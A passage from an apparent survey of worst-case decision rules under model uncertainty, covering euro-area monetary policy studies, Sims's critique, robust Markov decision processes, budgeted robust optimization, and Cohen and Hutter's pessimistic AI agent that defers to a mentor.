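- Two smaller models by Coenen and Wieland lie in between. They differ in how wage contracts work, and inflation is more persistent in the version called CW-F than in the version called CW-T.

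Kuester and Wieland looked for a formula for setting the central bank's interest rate. Its three parameters are how much weight to give last quarter's rate, how strongly to respond to inflation, and how strongly to respond to the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. The loss is the long-run variance of inflation, plus $\lambda$ times the variance of the output gap, plus half the variance of changes in the interest rate. A central bank with $\lambda = 0$ doesn't mind swings in output, and one with $\lambda = 1$ dislikes them as much as swings in inflation.

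A formula chosen for one model could perform badly in another. With $\lambda = 0$, the best formula for Smets–Wouters made the Area-Wide economy unstable and increased the loss in CW-F by 360%. With $\lambda = 1$, the best formula for the Area-Wide model left both Coenen–Wieland economies with no single predictable path. Kuester and Wieland then compared a formula that minimizes the equally weighted average loss over the four models with one that minimizes the worst loss.

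| Model | Best possible loss, λ = 0 | Equal weights, λ = 0 | Worst-case rule, λ = 0 | Best possible loss, λ = 1 | Equal weights, λ = 1 | Worst-case rule, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-F | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| CW-T | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Smets–Wouters | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Area-Wide | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

CW-F has by far the highest baseline loss, and it determines the decision just as model 2 did in the quadratic example. The worst-case rule reduces the loss in CW-F almost to its minimum, but it raises the loss in the Area-Wide model from 1.3 to 2.4 when $\lambda = 0$ and from 4.0 to 5.2 when $\lambda = 1$.

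The worst-case rule cut the worst loss by 7% for each value of $\lambda$ that Kuester and Wieland tried. The average loss rose by 17% when $\lambda = 0$, by 9% when $\lambda = 0.5$ and by 6% when $\lambda = 1$. They say the average loss rises by roughly 1% for each 1% cut in the worst loss, which is about right for $\lambda = 1$ but far too low for $\lambda = 0$, when the bank cares only about inflation. With $\lambda = 1$ and a penalty that grows with the tenth power of a deviation instead of its square, the worst loss falls by 19% and the average loss rises by 9%.

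They also worked out the least favourable weights, which are the model probabilities implied by the worst-case formula. CW-F has a weight of 100% when $\lambda = 0$, 98.9% when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 96.1% when $\lambda = 1$. The Area-Wide model has the rest, and CW-T and Smets–Wouters have none. The Area-Wide model's positive weight at $\lambda = 1$ is consistent with the table, where it ties with CW-F for the worst loss.

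Small mistakes also did more damage under the worst-case formula. The Area-Wide model does badly when interest rates adjust slowly, and the worst-case formula is already close to the point where the loss in that model rises steeply. The bank can cross that point by putting slightly more weight on last quarter's interest rate than it intended. The equal-weight formula leaves more room for error. The worst-case rule's protection against choosing the wrong model does not extend to mistakes in applying the chosen formula.

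Overall, the worst-case rule raised losses in the other models only moderately. One reason is that CW-F, the model with the highest losses, contributes most to an equal-weight average, so the equal-weight formula was already close to CW-F's best formula. Another is that all four models were conventional enough for the ECB to use, and none of them was as far from the others as model E is in the loan example. As a compromise, Kuester and Wieland suggest minimizing a blend of the average loss and the worst loss. For a bank that believed in CW-T but gave half the weight to the worst case, the implied probabilities were about 50% on CW-T and 48% to 50% on CW-F.

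### Sims's objection

The implied probabilities matter because of the economist Christopher Sims's objection to the worst-case rule as advice for central banks. *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (Sims, 2001) argues that a policymaker should put probabilities on the possibilities and minimize the expected loss. A worst-case policymaker who doesn't do this breaks the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if someone prefers one option to another whichever way an uncertain event turns out, they should also prefer it before they know the outcome.

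Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, between 25 and 75 of them red and the rest black. One ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and another pays $100 if it is black. The lowest expected value of either ticket is $25, so someone who judges each option by its worst case would prefer a certain $40 to either one. If a fair coin decides which ticket the person gets, the chance of winning is one half whatever the mix in the urn, so before the toss the person values the gamble at $50 and turns down the $40. After the toss, the person holds one of the two tickets and would rather have the $40, whichever way the coin landed.

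Someone like this can also lose money with certainty. Suppose they own both tickets, which together always pay $100. If they judge each offer separately, they will sell the red ticket for $30, because its worst expected value is $25, and then sell the black ticket for $30 for the same reason. They have exchanged a certain $100 for $60. Economists call a set of deals like this a *Dutch book*. It depends on the person considering each deal in isolation, a condition Sims includes in his argument. Someone with a single probability for red can't lose money this way, because the values they put on the two tickets always add up to $100.

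Sims also complained that the studies he criticized guarded against errors in the coefficients of one model but took more important matters for granted. He doubted that anyone knew whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, or how easily an economy could fall into a deflation that a central bank can't stop. The models in those studies ruled out such dangers by assumption, so a policymaker might believe they had dealt with uncertainty about the model when they had dealt with only a small part of it. The ensemble in Kuester and Wieland covers more of this uncertainty because its four models rest on different theories. But all four describe fluctuations around a fixed long-run state of the economy, and Kuester and Wieland leave uncertainty about that state to future work.

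Sims still saw a use for the worst-case rule, because it can reveal beliefs that a policymaker had not considered but might find reasonable on reflection. If the implied beliefs make no sense, the policymaker should discard the result. Kuester and Wieland calculated their implied probabilities in response to this argument. They thought most policymakers would find it too extreme to put a probability of 96% or more on one of four models.

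### Replies to Sims

Gilboa and Schmeidler had already shown in the 1980s that a person can break the sure-thing principle without contradicting themselves. Their conditions describe the person with the urn tickets quite well. One condition, *uncertainty aversion*, means that if someone is indifferent between two bets, they like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. The coin toss between the red and black tickets is such a mixture, and it's attractive because the tickets' uncertainties cancel out.

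Ordinary expected-utility theory requires that someone who prefers bet $f$ to bet $g$ still prefer it after mixing both with any third bet in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third bet has the same prospects whatever happens, because any other bet might offset the uncertainty in $f$ or $g$. They call this *certainty-independence*. They derived the worst-case rule from this condition, uncertainty aversion (a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either), and some ordinary conditions, such as never preferring a bet that is worse in every case. Unless the person is indifferent between all bets, their preferences also determine the set of probabilities uniquely.

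Later work connects this rule to a weaker one that is harder to dispute. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. In the loan example, adding 3 instead of 3.5 is objectively rational because its loss is lower under every model. Objective rationality doesn't settle the choice between adding 4 and adding nothing, because adding 4 is better under four models and worse under E. The worst-case rule settles that choice, but other rules would too.

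Barlevy acknowledges that this reply is limited. The axioms show that worst-case behaviour is coherent, but not that anyone should adopt it. The set of probabilities in the theorem comes from one person's preferences, whereas a central bank wants a set that reflects what nobody knows about the economy. The theorem also gives no reason why someone who follows the worst-case rule for one problem should follow it for another.

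Barlevy defends worst-case decisions by arguing that no single rule is correct when nobody knows the probabilities. The economist Lars Svensson had complained that very unlikely models can dominate a worst-case decision. Barlevy replies that without probabilities nobody can say the worst case is unlikely. He adds that the sure-thing principle is partly a matter of taste, because people who reject it in experiments often see nothing wrong with doing so. He also cites Menahem Yaari's finding that people who maximize expected utility can fall for some kinds of Dutch book too.

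The reply to Svensson is strongest when there is no evidence about the probabilities. Barlevy's example is a hiker who has walked one mile into a forest from a long, straight road, at right angles to it. The hiker takes a nap, wakes up with no idea which way the road lies, and can't see it through the trees. Walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle around the starting point could take 7.28 miles. Another path is certain to reach the road within about 6.40 miles, the shortest distance any path can guarantee. The hiker has no data on the road's direction, so calling the worst direction unlikely would be a guess. Sims's test can't be applied here, because no set of probabilities for the road's direction would make the 6.40-mile path the shortest on average. The conditions of the minimax theorem don't hold in this problem, so there may be no least favourable weights to examine.

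Data can often distinguish between the models in an ensemble. By 1975, the simulated bank in Cogley and Sargent had good grounds for calling two of its three models improbable. In such a case, the argument for minimax that nobody knows the models' probabilities is weak, and it makes more sense to ask which models the data have not yet ruled out.

In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) start from a single model that the policymaker regards as a useful approximation and surround it with distorted versions. An imaginary opponent picks the most harmful distortion, subject to a penalty that grows with its *relative entropy*, a measure of how easily data could distinguish the distorted model from the approximate one. The policymaker then chooses the best policy against this opponent. A large penalty results in the ordinary policy for the approximate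 model, and a smaller one makes the policymaker more cautious.

To decide how large the penalty should be, Hansen and Sargent ask how often a statistician would confuse the approximate model with the worst-case model. They use Laurence Ball's small model of an open economy and a sample of 147 observations. If the two models were identical, the statistician could only guess and would be wrong half the time. At a moderate level of caution, the statistician would still be wrong 25% of the time. Hansen and Sargent conclude that a central bank could reasonably want protection against a model that would be so hard to detect. The cautious policy does slightly worse than the ordinary one if Ball's model is exactly right, and better if the distortions are large enough.

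This answers the complaint that absurd models determine the decision, because the policymaker can choose a penalty that excludes easily detectable models. It does less to answer Sims's complaint about neglected dangers. Small distortions can be hard to detect, but a very different model can also be hard to reject if the data contain no relevant episode, and a search among small distortions of one model won't find it. For example, few countries have long records of deflation, so the data may provide little evidence about how one would unfold.

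### Worst-case policy is not always bolder or more timid

A "conservative" worst-case policy can mean doing more as well as doing less. In 1967, the economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strong an instrument is, but knows the probabilities, should use it less than one who is certain. Early studies of worst-case monetary policy found that uncertainty called for a stronger response, and some readers concluded that guarding against the worst case makes policy more aggressive. Barlevy argues that neither result is general and that whether policy becomes more or less aggressive depends on where the bad cases lie.

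In his example of the central bank and its instrument, the worst-case choice balances the losses at the two ends of the range for $b$, provided that the direction of the effect is certain. Suppose the bank's best guess for $b$ is 1, so it would use 2 units against a 2-point shock. If $b$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, the greater danger is that the instrument is stronger than expected, and the bank uses 1.33 units. If $b$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4, the greater danger is that it's weaker than expected, and the bank uses 2.5 units. If the range is symmetric around 1, the bank uses 2 units, as it would without uncertainty.

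Uncertainty about how long shocks last usually has the opposite effect. A bank that knows only that the persistence of shocks lies in some range around a positive value should react more strongly than one that is sure of the middle value, because underestimating a long-lasting shock means missing the target repeatedly. Barlevy notes that a bank with symmetric probabilities over the same range would also react more strongly, so the stronger reaction comes from the shape of the losses and not from attention to the worst case.

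Hansen and Sargent found stronger reactions for a similar reason. Outcomes in Ball's model are worst when errors persist over many periods, so the imaginary opponent turns the model's random shocks into persistent ones. The central bank protects itself by changing interest rates more aggressively.

A bank with two targets can pursue one more aggressively and the other more cautiously. In another of Barlevy's examples, the bank doesn't know how much output it must sacrifice to reduce inflation. In the worst case the sacrifice is large, so the bank holds output steadier and lets inflation move further from its target.

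In Kuester and Wieland's euro-area ensemble, the worst-case formula responds more strongly than the equal-weight formula to both inflation and output when $\lambda = 0$, and less strongly to both when $\lambda = 1$.

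## Worst cases that combine errors from different models

In the euro-area study, the worst case was always one complete model. Many methods instead pick the worst model separately for each part of a problem, such as each time step or each coefficient in a constraint, and then add up the results. The worst case can then use model A for one part and model B for the next, a combination that may match no model in the ensemble.

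Suppose a plan earns a reward at each of two steps. Model A predicts rewards of 1 and then 0, and model B predicts 0 and then 1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower figure at each step | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The models disagree about the timing but agree that the total is 1. A planner who takes the lower figure at each step values the plan at 0 and would swap it for a sure 0.5. The worst-case formula for the euro area matched a possible belief about the models, but here the plan is worth 1 whatever probabilities the planner gives to A and B, so no belief about them can justify taking 0.5.

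For any plan, with $r_i(t)$ the reward that model $i$ predicts at step $t$,

$$\sum_t \min_i r_i(t) \;\le\; \min_i \sum_t r_i(t)$$

The two sides are equal only if one model gives the lowest figure at every step. Otherwise the gap can be large. Suppose the $k$ models with independent normal errors from the previous section each estimate the reward at $T$ steps. The lowest estimate at each step is on average $e_k\sigma$ too low, so the stepwise total is on average $T e_k\sigma$ too low. A single model's errors partly cancel over the steps, so the lowest of the models' totals is on average only $\sqrt{T}\,e_k\sigma$ too low. With 5 models and 100 steps, the stepwise total is 116σ too low on average, and the lowest model total is 11.6σ too low. If each model makes the same error at every step, nothing cancels and the two totals are equal.

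Separate worst cases do no harm when a plan simply has to meet several requirements under every model. Meeting each requirement under all the models is the same thing as meeting all the requirements under each model. The trouble starts when someone adds separate worst cases together. (Taking the lowest reward for each response when training a language model also creates a composite, which a later section covers.)

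### Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

The best-studied case is planning over many steps, for which a *Markov decision process* is a standard model. At each step the decision maker is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible moves depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

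If the transition probabilities $P$ are known, the value $v(s)$ of a state is the best expected total from there onwards, and it satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

A planner can guess the values, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat with the values that result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This method, *dynamic programming*, is fast because the planner never has to compare whole policies.

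In a *robust* Markov decision process, the transition probabilities could be any in a given set, and the planner wants the policy with the best worst case. The obvious way to adapt the Bellman equation is to put a minimum over the set inside it, so that the planner assumes the worst probabilities separately in each state.

Suppose a driver has to cross two bridges. Under model A, the first bridge is open with probability 0.8 and the second is certainly open. Under model B, the reverse is true. The driver gets through with probability 0.8 under either model. Robust dynamic programming works backwards and picks the worst model at each step. At the second bridge the worst model is B, which gives 0.8. At the first bridge it is A, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A driver relying on this figure would instead take a boat that gets through 70% of the time. With ten bridges and ten models, each with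 a different bridge that might be closed, the stepwise figure falls to 0.11, although the probability of getting through is still 0.8 under every model.

The stepwise calculation is correct only if the opponent can choose separately in each state. Researchers call a set of models with this property *rectangular*, because any number from one interval can be paired with any number from another, and the pairs fill a rectangle. The two bridge models are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the calculation guards against all four corners, including the one where both bridges are doubtful. An ensemble of 5 models for a problem with 10 states can produce $5^{10}$ composites, or nearly 9.8 million, of which only five are in the ensemble. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), a study of planning with a finite list of models, calls such lists inherently non-rectangular.

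People assume rectangularity because dynamic programming depends on it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the stepwise formula gives the right worst-case value for all rewards, starting points and values of $\gamma$ exactly when the set, with all blends of its members added, is rectangular. For any other set, the formula gives the worst case over an enlarged set that includes the composites, so the planner's guarantee is valid but may be far too low.

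### One pair of models, four guarantees

Grand-Clément's notes include a small problem for comparing different degrees of linking. The decision maker chooses between two actions, one leading to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. From either state, the decision maker returns to the start one step later and chooses again. Action 1 leads to the good state under model A, and action 2 does under model B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest total reward the decision maker can guarantee depends on what the opponent is allowed to do.

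| What the opponent may choose | Best policy | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each action | No policy helps | 0 |
| One model, or a blend of the two, for both actions | Toss a coin every time | 2.37 |
| Model A or model B, fixed from the start | Toss a coin once, then learn from the result | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because the model is known | Always take the good action | 4.74 |

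In the first row, the opponent uses model B to judge action 1 and model A to judge action 2, so both actions lead to the bad state, an outcome neither model predicts. Sets that let the opponent choose separately for each state and action are called *sa-rectangular*. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write that these sets can produce overly conservative policies, and give this as the reason for interest in weaker assumptions.

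The most common of these is *s-rectangularity*, in which the opponent chooses separately for each state but must use one model for all the actions there. If exactly one of two actions succeeds under each model, choosing between them by coin toss succeeds half the time. Planning becomes moderately harder. With an sa-rectangular set, the planner finds the worst case of each action and picks the action whose worst case is best. The planner must instead solve a small game in every state when the set is s-rectangular, and the best policy may be random. Grand-Clément notes that a random policy can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

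In the third row, the first result shows which model is true, so the decision maker loses only on the first toss. If the set also contains the 50–50 blend of the two models, learning doesn't help and the guarantee is 2.37 again, because both actions succeed half the time under the blend. A planner with a finite ensemble should therefore be wary of methods that add blends for mathematical convenience.

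### Linking errors across states

An s-rectangular opponent can still make both bridges doubtful, because they are different states. One attempt to prevent this is the *r-rectangular* set, which models errors as having shared causes. Every transition in the set is a fixed mixture of $r$ underlying distributions, called factors, and the errors are in the factors, so a bad factor affects every state that uses it.

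Grand-Clément shows that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, any policy that ignores the past has the same worst case over an r-rectangular set as over the sa-rectangular enlargement of that set. The worst version of each factor is the one most likely to lead to low-value states. This version is the same wherever the factor appears, so requiring the opponent to use one version everywhere does not weaken it. If rewards also depend on the next state, the two worst cases can differ, but then finding the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard even with one factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proposes mixed sets, in which some states share factors and others vary freely. Grand-Clément remarks that all such sets behave like their rectangular enlargements for evaluating a policy, so it may be easier to use a rectangular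 set directly.

Another approach, known as "lightning does not strike twice", gives the planner one nominal set of transition probabilities and lets the opponent depart from it at most $m$ times. If each of the ten bridges is normally open, but a departure can lower its chance of being open to 0.8, the guaranteed chance of getting through is 0.8 with one departure, 0.51 with three, and 0.11 with no limit. Dynamic programming works again if the planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, which multiplies the number of states by $m+1$.

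The general version is a *k-rectangular* set, in which at most $k$ different sets of possibilities can remain for the states still to come, whatever part of the opponent's choices the planner has already seen. An s-rectangular set has $k = 1$, and the lightning model has $k = m+1$. For an ensemble of $n$ models, the planner must track which models are still compatible with everything seen so far. There can be up to $2^n - 1$ such groups of models, which is 31 for 5 models and over a million for 20.

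A k-rectangular planner must also see the probabilities that the opponent used, but a real driver sees only that a bridge was open, not whether the chance of that was 80% or 100%. The method requires a fixed number of steps and no repeated visits to a state, and Grand-Clément says it is unclear how to extend it to problems without an end.

### Making the opponent commit to one model

The most direct remedy is to make the opponent choose one model and keep it. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) recounts how researchers have arrived at planning with several candidate models more than once, under names such as multi-model and multiple-environment Markov decision processes. With a finite ensemble, the planner can easily check a given policy by evaluating it under each model and taking the lowest result, but finding the best policy is much harder.

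Kitamura and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard when the set is a finite list of models. They also disproved a claim made by several authors, including Kitamura in an earlier paper, that a planner who keeps making small improvements to a policy against its current worst model will always end up near the best policy. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two models. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and always taking the first has a worst-case cost of 0.1. But every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a planner who starts there and takes small steps stays there. These results apply to policies that depend only on the current state.

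The problem is no easier for continuous regions. Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be as hard as deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a standard NP-hard problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general planning problem is strongly NP-hard for both convex and non-convex sets.

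Yet it is often natural for a region to link errors in different states. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of a confidence region around transition probabilities estimated from data. The region limits the total error, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. In another example from the paper, a patient's genes and age affect the transitions between many states of health at once. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a simple region of this kind, with one budget for the distance from the nominal probabilities across all states.

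Wang and Si review progress on such sets, including methods that improve a policy gradually. One of these methods finds a policy's exact worst case but requires significant computation. They also credit Kumar and colleagues with a family of linked sets, and for one version of it a planner can find that worst case in polynomial time.

Wang and Si's own result concerns decision makers who care only about long-run average reward. They prove, without requiring rectangularity, that a policy that learns as it goes is optimal in the worst case if its total shortfall behind the best policy for the true model grows more slowly than time, whichever model in the set is true. The policy guarantees the lowest of the best average rewards that could be achieved under each model by someone who knew it. They show that such policies exist if, roughly speaking, no early mistake can permanently cut the decision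 maker off from the better states.

Learning loses reward because the decision maker has to keep trying actions that may be bad, and a long-run average doesn't show this loss. Wang and Si therefore construct a policy that begins with the best actions for the worst model, tests whether the observed moves fit that model, and switches to learning if the test rejects it. However long the process runs, the policy's expected total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below the total implied by the guaranteed average. This doesn't help a driver with only one delivery to make, who has no time to learn.

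### A budget of errors for a single decision

Composites also arise when there is only one decision. Suppose a shipper chooses amounts $x_j$ of various goods. The estimated weight of a unit of good $j$ is $a_j$, the true weight may differ from this by up to $d_j$, and the total must not exceed $b$. In 1973 A. L. Soyster published a robust form of linear programming that amounts to putting every coefficient at its worst value at once:

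$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \sum_j d_j |x_j| \le b$$

This is the static counterpart of a rectangular set. It protects against every combination of errors, including the one where every estimate is too low by the largest possible amount.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less extreme version in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The user picks a budget $\Gamma$ between 0 and the number of uncertain coefficients $n$, and the constraint becomes

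$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{\substack{0 \le z_j \le 1 \\ \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma}} \; \sum_j d_j |x_j| z_j \;\le\; b$$

If $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the added term is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values of $d_j|x_j|$, so the constraint holds as long as at most $\Gamma$ coefficients are wrong. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ ignores the uncertainty, and $\Gamma = n$ gives Soyster's rule. The maximum inside the constraint is a small linear program, and Bertsimas and Sim replaced it with an equivalent minimum, $\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j \max(d_j|x_j| - \lambda,\, 0)$, so the whole problem remains linear and nearly as easy to solve as before.

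The constraint usually holds even if more than $\Gamma$ coefficients go wrong, because some errors offset others. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, then

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

The reason is easiest to see when every $d_j|x_j|$ is the same. The constraint can then fail only if the errors, each measured as a fraction of its maximum, add up to more than $\Gamma$. A sum of $n$ independent errors with mean zero is typically on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, so a budget of a few times $\sqrt{n}$ is enough to make a violation unlikely. They also derived a sharper bound, under which keeping the chance of violation below 1% takes a budget of about 24 for 100 uncertain coefficients and about 105 for 2,000.

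One of their examples is a cargo problem with 200 items to accept or reject and a weight limit of 4,000. Each item's estimated weight is between 20 and 29 and could be off by 10%.

| Budget Γ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value of the cargo | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

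Giving up 1.54% of the value reduces the chance of an overweight load from about one half to under 1%. Full protection requires giving up more than three times as much.

These probabilities hold only if the errors are independent, and errors in an ensemble often aren't. If a faulty scale means that the items are equally likely to be all 10% heavier or all 10% lighter than estimated, the load chosen with $\Gamma = 36.8$ weighs about 4,300 half the time. If the uncertainty comes from a finite list of models, the shipper doesn't need a budget. They can write one weight constraint for each model, as in the ceiling program, which keeps each model's errors together with little extra computation. A budget is more useful when the shipper has only a range for each coefficient.

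### Worst cases with a good alternative

A budget still leaves some odd worst cases in the set. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) studies problems such as finding the shortest path through a network when a budget limits the uncertain delays.

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher has two routes during a storm. The direct road normally takes 10 minutes, and flooding could add up to 20. The detour has three stretches that normally take 5 minutes each, and flooding could add up to 5 minutes to each. The budget is $\Gamma = 1$, which allows one fully flooded stretch or partial floods that add up to one. The direct road takes 30 minutes at worst and the detour takes 20, so the worst-case rule selects the detour. But the detour takes 20 minutes only when all the flooding is on it. The direct road is then dry, and a dispatcher who knew this would send the ambulance that way in 10 minutes.

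Sturt proves that this happens under fairly mild conditions. One sufficient condition is that the robust route has at least $\Gamma$ stretches and shares none of them with some route that is best in normal conditions. In every worst case for the robust route, the best possible travel time is then the same as it would be without delays.

A dispatcher with local knowledge can use this fact. If the dispatcher believes the storm is widespread enough that even the best route takes at least 14 minutes, the direct road must have at least a fifth of the flooding, and the detour's worst time falls from 20 minutes to 19. The budget allows this minimum to be as high as 18 minutes, which would lower the detour's worst time to 18. If the belief is wrong, the original guarantee of 20 minutes still holds.

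Sturt tested the idea on 20 random networks with 60 points and 295 links, a budget of 3, and delays of up to eight times a link's normal length. Six of the networks met his sufficient conditions. In 19 of the 20, the strongest belief allowed by the budget would improve the guarantee, and the ordinary robust guarantee was on average 1.39 times as long as the improved one.

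## Removing implausible models from the set

Data can justify removing a model from the set. If the bank's past decisions make one of its five models very unlikely, the applicant can drop that model and apply the worst-case rule to the other four. The applicant then has no protection if the dropped model is correct, so the method depends on having good grounds for dropping it.

### A 95% set for the loan applicant

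The applicant starts with a *prior*, the probability of each model before seeing any data. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each model's prior by the probability of the data under that model, then rescale the results to add up to one. The results are the *posterior* probabilities. Suppose the applicant gives each model a prior of 20% and learns that the bank approved someone who added 5. Models A to D approve such a person and model E refuses. If the bank's staff follow the model 90% of the time, this one approval cuts E's probability from 20% to about 3%.

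Suppose that, after a little more evidence, the posterior probabilities are 30% for A, 25% each for B and C, 17% for D and 3% for E. To build a 95% set, the applicant includes models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds 95%. Models A to D total 97%, so E is excluded. Adding 4 then has a worst loss of 4, and no other amount has a smaller one, so the applicant, who previously did nothing because of E, now adds 4.

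The result depends on the cutoff, which the table calls $\beta$. The last two columns use all five models with their posterior probabilities.

| Cutoff β | Models in the set | Amount added | Worst loss in the set | Chance of refusal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | A | 2 | 2 | 70% | 9 |
| 30% to just under 80% | A and B, or A to C | 3 | 3 | 20% | 5 |
| 80% to just under 97% | A to D | 4 | 4 | 3% | **4.3** |
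| 97% or more | All five | 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

If the cutoff is too low, the applicant is exposed to models that are quite likely, and if it is too high, E stays in the set. At 95%, the applicant ignores E completely while its probability is below 5% and does nothing once it reaches 5%. So trimming the set helps only against very improbable models. When E's probability is between 5% and 60%, the applicant is as cautious as before, although the average rule would still add 4.

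Trimming also loses an advantage of the worst-case rule, under which copies of a model make no difference. Suppose the bank's engineers replace D with ten near-copies, each with a probability of 1.7%. E now ranks above all of them. A, B, C and E add up to 83%, so the set must include eight of the copies to pass 95%. With E back in the set, the applicant does nothing, although the evidence is the same.

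Trimming would also have helped the simulated central bank described earlier. By 1975 a 95% set would have contained only the bank's most probable model, so infinite losses under the other models would no longer have ruled out zero inflation.

### An agent that plans for the worst of its likely models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, used this kind of set to design an idealized AI agent that avoids disasters nobody has described to it. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has a list of *world-models*, possibly an infinite one, and each gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of events. At each step the agent

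1. updates the posterior probability of every world-model;
2. ranks the models and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$;
3. computes the expected future reward of every policy under each model it has kept, with less weight on later rewards, and notes the lowest figure;
4. follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest.

In symbols, with $V^\pi_\nu$ the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ the models it has kept, the agent follows

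$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

An agent like this rarely has a reason to try anything new, so it might never find out that an untried action is good. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can act in the agent's place. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their posterior probabilities, and computes the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its guaranteed value by more than a random positive amount, or if its guaranteed value is zero. For example, if the agent can guarantee 0.4, the value of letting the mentor act is 0.7, and the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time.

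Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. This is because a world-model can keep its weight only if its predictions about what actually happens become as good as the true model's. Eventually all the models in the set agree about the results of the agent's usual behaviour, so the worst case for that behaviour is close to the truth. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

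Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. Take any event $E$, such as a particular kind of accident, and call the true world-model $\mu$. Now imagine a copy, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. While $E$ has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their probabilities. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep $\mu_E$ in the set, every plan that causes $E$ immediately has a guaranteed value of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if they are all worth zero, defers to the mentor. With $w(\mu_E)$ the prior probability of the copy,

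$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even know what it is. But the bound needs a lot of pessimism. If the copy has a probability of one in a million, a 99% assurance requires a $\beta$ of at least 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act for a long time first helps only partly, because it can raise the probability of $\mu$, but the probability of $\mu_E$ stays at the same fraction of that.

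This conservatism is also permanent, unlike the loan applicant's. One approval is strong evidence against model E, but no amount of ordinary experience is evidence against a model that makes different predictions only after something unprecedented happens. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing any new kind of accident would also avoid causing any new kind of success. It would leave that to a mentor it consults less and less.

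The proofs assume that the true world-model and the mentor's real policy are on the agent's lists, with positive prior probability. The safety theorem also assumes that the list of world-models includes every one that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and that a computer can recognize $E$ within similar limits. The agent needs unlimited computing power unless its list of world-models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and they note that bounds on total lost reward are impossible in general because some environments contain inescapable traps.

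The definition makes the opponent choose one model for the whole future, but the agent's pseudocode takes the minimum over models again at every step. This allows the composites described in the previous section, so the pseudocode can give a plan a far lower value than the definition does.

### A guardrail based on cautious theories

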